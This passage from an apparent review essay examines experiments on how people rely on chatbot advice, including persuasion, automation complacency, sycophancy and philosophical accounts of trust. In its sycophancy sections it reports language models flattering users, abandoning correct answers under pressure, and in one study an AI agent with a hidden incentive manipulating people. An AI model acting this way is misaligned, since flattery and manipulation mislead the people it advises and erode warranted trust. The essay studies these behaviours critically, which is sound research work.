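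A perfect record made the chatbot more persuasive but did not help the human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. People may be more inclined to expect past performance to continue with a machine than with a person. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the human advisers may not have got credit for being right because their explanations were poor.

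Participants followed the human advisers less often than the chatbot, but they may have been better at judging when to follow them. In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of people when they were right and 33 per cent when they were wrong, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for the chatbot. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 1.15 for the chatbot, and the same ratios add up to 1.32 for the human advisers. The experiment was too small to establish that this difference is real. If it is, part of the reason may be that people are bad at defending what they don't believe, since human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer that they had rejected themselves.

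The chatbot persuaded so many people in the first conversation that a good record could add little. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see errors. Their planned comparison found no significant rise in persuasion between the first conversation and the fifth, but the chatbot had been right more often in the first conversations than in the last ones, which could have hidden a rise. A comparison that partly avoided this problem found an increase from 74 to 90 per cent after a perfect record. This analysis was unplanned, and the result was only marginal when it included all the first conversations.

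In the combined experiments, people's ability to resist the chatbot's wrong answers depended heavily on how confident they were initially. The chatbot was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when right than when wrong for people who began 90 per cent confident, but only about 1 point more for those who began 50 per cent confident. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in about a fifth of their original answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

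### Following a chatbot on reasoning puzzles

Jones and colleagues required everyone in their experiments to talk to the adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to consult one. The 359 participants in their main experiment worked on seven puzzles that, like the sourdough question, have a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of the participants had ChatGPT on the screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

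Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. They were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their answers, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

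Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator for part of a problem while staying in charge of the whole.

The figure of 79.8 per cent exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided, so some participants would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference on the puzzles where people did not consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they did, which is still a large effect.

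It is harder to say whether relying on ChatGPT in this way amounts to surrender, because the experiment recorded people's answers but not how they thought. Someone who had found ChatGPT reliable on other problems could sensibly expect it to be right on these. The researchers had secretly made it wrong about half the time, and each participant had seven puzzles in which to notice. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

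In another experiment, with 450 people, they paid half the participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

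Participants who got payment and feedback followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, as appropriate reliance requires. They can't have done this just by learning the chatbot's record, because it was wrong at random. They must have judged more of the puzzles for themselves, which is consistent with their better results without the chatbot. In this experiment, a mixed record was associated with more independent thought, although the experiment cannot separate the effects of feedback and payment. Even these participants solved far fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot.

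In the main experiment, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking solved more of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that such people were harder to persuade. Those who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade.

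### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A user who doubts an adviser but knows nothing about the subject can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they did not know.

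The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so a language model trained on text would probably make up an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. It was therefore as consistently wrong as the always-wrong chatbot, but knowing that an answer was wrong would not have helped much because so many other colours were possible.

In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 44 per cent of the time when they had no access to AI advice and 3 per cent of the time when they could ask for it. In an earlier version, in which the tool sometimes failed to respond, the share fell from 36 to 6 per cent. Access to advice also reduced accuracy. In one later experiment, accuracy fell from 28 to 10 per cent while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. In another, accuracy fell from 28 to 11 per cent.

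When a wrong answer has no penalty, participants have little reason to admit ignorance, and passing on the tool's guess is not clearly a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor charged them for "I don't know". Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Participants asked for advice slightly less often, and their accuracy with the tool rose from 10 to 17 per cent. However, they still said "I don't know" only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent among people without the tool.

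By these figures, people with the tool lost about 6 cents a question on average. Those without it lost between 1 and 3 cents, depending on whether the accuracy figures count the questions they declined. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question. Unlike in the flight simulation, the cost of an error was explicit, and people relied on the tool far too much.

Reminding participants of the stakes before every question raised the share of "I don't know" answers among those with the tool to 8 per cent, against 41 per cent among those without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, and the shares were almost the same, at 7 and 39 per cent.

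A more capable model would have got many of these questions right. The researchers tried three others, including GPT-5.5, and all of them were often correct on every question except the hardest. The experiments therefore show how people treat a plausible but wrong answer, but don't measure how often chatbots mislead people about films. Someone who had found such tools reliable on better-documented subjects would have had no obvious reason to expect this one to get the colour of a uniform wrong.

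### Missing steps in a plan

Advice can also be bad because it leaves something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could request a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed an important step. They saw a warning that such systems make mistakes and a suggestion to check important information. The researchers offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event.

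People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI system and themselves.

The prize was a weak incentive. If all 200 people had an equal chance of winning, it was worth 5 cents per plan to each of them, so the result provides little evidence of how carefully people check when they have much to lose. An omission is also harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the screen looks wrong and participants would have had to think of the missing step themselves. The advice had the same kind of flaw all four times, but nobody pointed this out between plans, so people had little chance to learn to look for it. The bakery owner is in the same position if her chatbot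 regularly leaves out a permit she has never heard of.

Colombatto and colleagues asked participants before each plan how confident they were in the system's information, and Jones and colleagues asked at the end how often the adviser had been wrong. Both questions are about expected accuracy. None of the researchers in these experiments asked people to predict an answer before seeing it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the apartment model. Participants also had only four to seven tasks each in which to learn the adviser's habits. The bakery owner, who can write out her chatbot's reply before seeing it, had about a dozen replies to learn from.

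## Experiments with advisers that are expected to agree

Suppose the bakery owner correctly predicts that her chatbot will praise her plan. The earlier calculation for an agreeable chatbot implies that she should disregard the praise, but she may count it as support.

### How common sycophancy is

Sycophancy arises partly in training. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers ask people to rate its answers and adjust it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues (2023) documented this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers under pressure from users and gave more favourable feedback on work that users said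 was their own.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models giving advice endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the case of someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

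That case came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. On 2,000 posts in which the community had condemned the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the models favour the user, because a model that answered at random would have scored about the same. The comparison on general requests for advice is better evidence, because human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and the models did so much more often.

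Naveed and Fain measured sycophancy in a newer but small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, under different instructions. In one test the user stated an opinion, and in another the user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
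| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

If users' opinions were evenly divided between two sides, a model that ignored those opinions would agree with users half the time. The uninstructed model agreed well over half the time, and an instruction removed most of the excess. Neither study covers the newest leading models, so how often they agree with users remains uncertain.

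### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on scales that run to 7.

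| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Perceived quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
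| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who had imagined a dispute also wrote to the other person in it. Three-quarters of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read affirmation.

These effects are differences between flattery and criticism, not between flattery and ordinary advice. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Both verdicts were therefore settled before the user described the conflict, and the criticism was worth no more as evidence than the praise. If participants had known this and ignored both verdicts, the two groups should have ended up with similar opinions of themselves,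 but they differed by a full point.

The criticism may account for some of that point. Because of this possibility, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

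Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot described it as objective, fair or honest about as often as participants who talked to the critical one described theirs. In the second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers told some people in that experiment that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but affirmation influenced them just as much.

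Making a chatbot more agreeable does not always make people trust it more. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Another 198 people asked for its comments on emails they had written. Users rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the uninstructed version. The two versions told to be more agreeable did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a small difference. Users may also have been so used to agreeable chatbots that more agreement had little effect on them.

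The version of the model did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. People who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions, which may be a benefit if they had been overconfident.

### Agreement as evidence

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument about agreeable examples with a game in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences.

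| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked, without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who believes that the numbers go up by two could predict that an agreeable chatbot will offer a sequence like 8, 10, 12. That sequence fits both her guess and the real rule, so she can't use it to tell which is correct. Yet participants became more confident after seeing such examples. Random sequences often broke the pattern people had in mind. Most people who saw them still failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their guesses.

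The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule. Praise therefore did not seem to add to the harm, which probably came mostly from the choice of examples.

Batista and Griffiths point out that the game is abstract and the stakes are low. Participants knew only that they would be working with an AI agent, and had two further sequences from which to work out how the agent chose them. The experiment shows that people take agreeable examples as support when they have little reason to suspect them, but it doesn't test what people do when they expect the agreement.

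### Whether users discount the agreement

People often fail to notice that a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on technical problems with chatbots of high and low sycophancy. Their ratings of how helpful and reliable the chatbots were suggest that most did not notice how much more one agreed with them. Five noticed slight differences but put them down to other things, such as tone or formatting. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot offered no alternatives because the questions were not open-ended enough.

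Users who notice that a chatbot is sycophantic react in different ways. Chandra and colleagues summarise four studies in which some people became more sceptical of the chatbot, while others accepted or even welcomed its flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar division in online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9 per cent of the discussions included serious concerns about sycophancy, for example that it validates harmful thoughts, but some users defended it as a legitimate psychotherapy technique.

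A warning could make users expect agreement. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner above the conversation saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A second group's banner added that such validation harms relationships and well-being. A third group saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect, and a fourth saw no banner.

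The two warnings about agreement reduced trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its competence by 0.11. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. People also felt just as understood and cared for as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not seem personally relevant, or that flattery works through feelings that a warning does not change. They cite Chan and Sengupta (2010), who found that flattery influenced people even though they recognised it as insincere.

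The title overstates the contrast between perceptions and influence. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they reduced trust in the chatbot's competence. The true reductions could plausibly be as large as 0.19 and 0.20, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

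Even a reduction of 0.20 would be small. In the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, which used the same instructions for flattery, a rough conversion from their figures suggests that participants' belief that they were right differed by about 0.6 standard deviations between the flattering and critical chatbots. The warning would have removed at most a third of that difference. It could have removed a larger share of the effect of flattery alone, because flattery may account for only part of the difference.

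Showing users which statements to distrust may work better than only warning them that a chatbot may flatter them, because it gives them more specific information. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent with a hidden incentive, and an interface revealed its manipulative tactics to some of them. These people changed their beliefs significantly less than the others. They also rated the agent's advice lower, even after everyone had learned about its incentive. The agent was trying to manipulate people, not agree with them, so the result may not apply to sycophancy.

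In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, occasional flattery was more dangerous than constant flattery for a user who knew that her chatbot might be sycophantic. When between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, her risk of becoming certain of a falsehood was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. From 60 per cent upwards the risk declined, because she soon noticed the pattern and stopped learning from the replies. She was more vulnerable when the chatbot could report only true facts than when it could also invent them, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias. A chatbot whose flattery is highly predictable may therefore do a wary user less harm than one that sometimes disagrees.

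No published experiment appears to have asked people, before a chatbot replies, whether they expect it to agree with them, so nobody knows whether those who expect agreement discount it more than those who do not. The warning experiment comes closest, but its participants were only told what the chatbot might do, not asked what they expected it to say about their own conflict. Researchers could have people guess each answer before seeing it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the apartment model, and then check whether expected agreement changes beliefs less than unexpected agreement.

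### Wording a question to get a particular answer

A user who expects agreement can choose the answer by how she words her question. If the bakery owner writes that she is sure her plan is sound and asks whether the chatbot agrees, it will probably say yes. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a simple statement of belief, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

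The evidence that people word questions in this way comes from search engines. According to Batista and Griffiths, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people often search for terms that reflect what they already believe, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The results then support the belief. People do not recognise that their searches are biased, and they do not correct for it unless prompted.

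The answer is more misleading for these people because they don't realise that their wording led to it, so they will take it for an independent opinion. Someone who deliberately words a question to get a yes has good reason to know that the yes proves nothing, although she may still find it reassuring or show it to her bank.

Naveed and Fain tested for sycophancy by describing the same conflict to a model from both sides and counting how often the model told each party that they were in the right. This resembles the bakery owner's trick of presenting her plan as a friend's.

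### Choosing an adviser that will agree

Users can also choose whom to ask, instead of changing the question. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot, but each had used only one and so did not have to choose between chatbots. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, the user could go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation.

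The researchers used a questionnaire to find out which of the two values in each dilemma mattered more to a participant, and treated the option that this value favoured as the participant's own decision. If she put caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply as follows:

- The first matched both her decision and her reasons, and recommended the party because being there shows that she cares.
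- The second matched only her decision, and recommended the party because it would strengthen her reputation.
- The third matched only her reasons, and recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

Each adviser followed the same pattern in all eight dilemmas. Participants read the three replies side by side and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the adviser that matched their reasons but not their decision 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a different recommendation if it is based on what they care about.

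Another explanation is that participants chose advisers who agreed with them. The researchers inferred what people would decide from the questionnaire rather than asking them. Suppose the questionnaire was right 60 per cent of the time. In those cases, two advisers recommended what the participant wanted, and in the other 40 per cent only the third did. If participants cared only about the recommendation, the advisers would get 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the choices, almost exactly as observed. This explanation also fits the finding that matching reasons made no detectable difference between the two advisers that recommended the same thing.

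Participants then chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say, so they had to rely on what they had learned about each one. Compared with the earlier choices, the adviser that matched both decision and reasons gained about 13 percentage points on the one that matched only reasons. No adviser had a reliable lead, so there is little sign that people sought out the one most likely to agree. Participants could also choose no adviser, and did so in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult it, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf.

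### Shared values and predictable disagreement

An adviser that shares a person's values can still offer useful criticism. Whether a mother should take a promotion or keep more time for her children depends partly on how much each matters to her, so an adviser that considered only income would be a poor guide, however independent it was. But the decision also depends on facts, such as how many evenings the new job would take up. An adviser that shares her priorities may have relevant information that she lacks, and if it recommends against her plan, she can't dismiss the objection as a difference in values. Its agreement gives her little information only if she chose it because she knew what it would recommend.

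It is hard to know whether an AI adviser really shares a user's values. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three companies' shares as investments, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers assigned the chatbot a ranking to argue for, without regard to the participant's first choice. When the chatbot framed its arguments to fit the participant's circumstances and values, the proportion of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. These participants felt more influenced by the chatbot but did not trust it detectably more. The experiment shows that a chatbot can tailor its reasons to a user's values even when its recommendation has nothing to do with them. It can't show that anyone made a worse choice, because several rankings were defensible.

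Always disagreeing does not make an adviser better either. If a chatbot objects to every plan, the bakery owner can predict its answer as easily as if it praised every plan, and she learns as little. In the number game, participants found the rule about half as often when the chatbot's sequences were chosen to contradict their guesses as when the sequences were random. Each group had roughly 100 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A chatbot that contradicts a user's guess still bases its answer on that guess, so it may challenge only the assumption she has stated. If she guesses that the numbers must go up by two, the sequence 2, 8, 14 shows her that they need not, but she can still believe that they have to go up.

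Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to change its position only if the user gave new evidence or a good reason. Its agreement should therefore be more informative than that of the other versions, but users found it the least satisfying.

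## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Lee and See count a person's confidence in a machine as trust. Many philosophers would call it reliance, meaning depending on someone or something to behave in a certain way. For most of them, trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as the philosopher Katherine Hawley puts it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They disagree about what the extra factor is, but on most accounts being able to predict someone does not supply it.

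### Kant's neighbours

Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, gave what has become the standard example of reliance without trust. Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock; in the popular story, they set their watches by his daily walk. He had never undertaken to tell anyone the time. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, his neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust.

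Baier therefore uses betrayal to distinguish trust from reliance. People who trust someone may rightly feel betrayed, or at least let down, if that person fails them, whereas people who merely rely on someone can only rightly feel disappointed. A neighbour who relied on Kant and missed his coach might still have felt betrayed, but the feeling would not have been warranted.

Kant's neighbours could predict him about as well as anyone can predict another person. But they had no reason to think that he kept his habits for their sake, or that he would consider their plans if he wanted to stay in bed. Baier first defines trust as accepting that another person could show us ill will, or a lack of goodwill, while not expecting them to.

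Predictability can even reduce trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. If trust were the same as predictability, they argue, people would trust a colleague who consistently ignored their needs and served himself. A manager who always punishes whoever brings him bad news is also predictable, which is why his staff don't risk bringing him any.

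An adviser can have the same effect. Suppose the bakery owner's bank offers a chatbot that tells her to keep her job and save for another year, whatever plan she describes. Since she knows what it will say, she may stop telling it about the plans she most wants to carry out, and so never learn about the specific risks it would have listed.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier thinks that to trust someone is also to rely on their goodwill. In her example, customers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to make him guard the food against poisoners, but they may also trust him to want them not to come to harm. The philosopher Karen Jones adds that the person we trust should be moved by the thought that we are counting on her.

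Onora O'Neill objected to Baier's emphasis on goodwill because a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, reports that most theorists have since abandoned that emphasis. Hawley bases trust on commitment instead. In her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a woman regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who has come to count on the leftovers relies on her but does not trust her to provide lunch, because she has not committed to doing so. If she had promised to share it, he could trust her to.

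On Richard Holton's account, people trust someone when they rely on him and are ready to feel betrayed if he fails them. For the political scientist Russell Hardin, people trust someone when they think he has an incentive to take their interests seriously, typically because he wants the relationship to continue.

Under these accounts, equally predictable advisers can differ in whether they can be trusted. Suppose three people always give the bakery owner the same advice as the bank's chatbot, and she can predict all three perfectly. Her aunt tells her to wait out of worry for her, her accountant because he has agreed to warn her about risks, and a loan officer because he will get the blame if she can't repay. On Baier's account she can trust the aunt, and on Hawley's she can trust the accountant even if he doesn't care about her. On either account she can only rely on the loan officer. On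 Hardin's she might trust him too, if he wants to keep her as a customer and so has a reason to consider what is good for her.

Hardin's condition is hard for a commercial adviser to meet, because a company can keep a customer without serving her interests. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them.

### Machines without motives

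A bank's chatbot can give the same answer as an aunt, an accountant or a loan officer, but it may have no motive at all. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) concludes from this that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them. It responds to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it.

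Ryan accepts that a user can have confidence in an AI system, believe that it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but he argues that it cannot betray her. It can't act out of goodwill, because it feels nothing and its decisions don't matter to it. It also can't honour or break an obligation, because it can't be morally responsible. The user can only predict what it will do from its past behaviour. Some theorists call this the rational account of trust, but Ryan regards it as a form of reliance. He cites the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees can predict his conduct from his record, so the rational account implies, implausibly, that they can trust him.

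Ryan also discusses a case imagined by Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur won't drive through a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software didn't allow it to do anything else. If the bakery owner turns down an excellent lease on the advice of the bank's chatbot, she can likewise be disappointed with it, but it would have given anyone the same answer.

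She may still have a complaint against the bank. Baier holds that people can trust firms, and Ryan allows that they can trust a company, or at least the people in it, while only relying on its software. If the bank advertised an impartial assessment of business plans and supplied a program that gives every plan the same answer, the bank has let her down. Ryan worries that calling the program itself trustworthy would help the bank escape blame.

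Ryan's concern about responsibility is the stronger part of his argument. O'Neill's example of the doctor suggests that trust may not require feelings, so a machine's lack of them may not rule out trusting it. But someone has to answer for bad advice, and at present only people and organisations can. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, which doesn't describe a general-purpose chatbot well. Still, his points about feelings and responsibility don't depend on how many tasks a system can do.

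People say they trust machines, and some feel betrayed by them. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition is more permissive because it requires only that the trusting person perceive the other party as acting with a will of its own. A user who sees her chatbot that way could trust it by their definition, even if she is wrong.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen argues that people can trust objects, even though objects have no motives or commitments. In this form of trust, a person relies on something without questioning whether it will do what she needs. She is disposed both to accept that it will work and to turn aside questions about whether it will. Someone who trusts the ground walks on it while thinking about other things. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she still relies on the ground because she has nowhere else to step, but she no longer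 trusts it and tests it at each step.

This kind of trust can disappear while a person's predictions stay the same. After another driver swerved across a road and hit his car, Nguyen's opinion of the average driver didn't change and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. Similarly, a novice climber may have every reason to think her rope will hold and still be unable to trust it.

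Nguyen accepts Baier's test but thinks objects can pass it. People who have lived through earthquakes describe feeling betrayed by the ground. He compares this to feeling betrayed by one's own memory or hands, because in both cases something a person had treated as part of herself has failed. The attitude he describes is recognisable even if the ground cannot literally betray anyone.

The bakery owner could predict the cautious chatbot's answer without trusting it in Nguyen's sense. She might know that it will tell her to wait, but still ask every time whether the plan really calls for waiting. She would trust it if she put each plan aside when it told her to, without asking that question. A first-time user could trust it in the same way without being able to predict its answer.

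Nguyen's account of trust is the closest of the philosophical accounts to what the experiments on complacency measured. Nguyen argues that people with limited attention have to leave many things unquestioned, and that an experienced climber can concentrate on the climb because she no longer thinks about the rope. The operators in the flight simulation likewise had other work to do while an automatic routine monitored their gauges. But this kind of trust resists ordinary evidence against it, so a user who trusts an adviser in this way may be slow to notice that it has got worse. In an essay for the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen writes that such trust opens gateways into the mind that are "enormously efficient – and dangerous".

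Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, denies that trust is basically reliance with something added. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she describes a primitive stance of trust that comes before justified belief and extends to people, one's senses, objects and the environment. If she is right, a machine's lack of goodwill or commitments does not by itself rule out trusting it in this basic sense. But an adult who consults a chatbot about a lease can already reason and gather evidence without it, so her trust in the chatbot seems less basic than her trust in her own eyes.

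Both the goodwill account and Nguyen's imply that someone can rely on an adviser appropriately without trusting it. In discussing Baier, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. A user who checks the chatbot's answers on permits and overrules the wrong ones may be using it very well, but she does not trust it on permits under either account.

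### Trust as anticipation

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) propose a definition of trust that gives prediction a larger role. On their definition, a user trusts an AI model if she believes that it can keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. A "contract" is any behaviour she expects of the model, such as giving right answers or protecting her privacy. In their account, she trusts the model so that she can anticipate that it will keep to the contract when she can't be certain.

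Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss. An explanation then shows that it is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others. The model is no more accurate, but a user can now judge when to believe it. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct really means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which requires its errors to be predictable.

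The example of the cautious chatbot shows why the contract has to be explicit. Suppose the chatbot warns people about every plan they show it, and 40 of every 100 plans are unsound. It then keeps the contract "warn me about every unsound plan" but breaks the contract "warn me only about unsound plans" 60 times. The bakery owner can therefore trust it to keep the first contract and distrust it on the second, even though she predicts all 100 answers correctly.

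Researchers call the ability to predict a model's answers to individual cases simulatability. Jacovi and colleagues consider it useful for assessing whether users can anticipate a model, but warn against relying on it alone, because successful anticipation does not show that trust is warranted. They are less clear about what they mean by anticipation, which is sometimes the belief that a model will work as intended and sometimes the ability to foresee what it will do. If the bakery owner wants the cautious chatbot to distinguish good plans from bad ones, she can foresee what it will say without believing that it will work as intended.

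They define trust as warranted when it is caused by the model's ability to keep to the contract. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polish and accuracy often go together, since both cost money, so the model she trusts may be accurate. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would not fall if the model got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

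Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust in a model, changing how good the model really is, and measuring their trust again. The chatbot experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues came close to this test, but they compared different groups of people and measured how often participants followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot's accuracy affected how often participants followed its advice only when they received feedback.

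A model's ability can lead a user to trust it in two ways. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model reasons and that reasoning fits her idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who supports her claims with respected studies. It is extrinsic when it comes from the model's results, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. These correspond closely to what Lee and See call process and performance. The bakery owner might have neither kind of trust in the chatbot's judgement of permits, because she does not know what good reasoning about permits looks like and rarely learns whether the advice was right.

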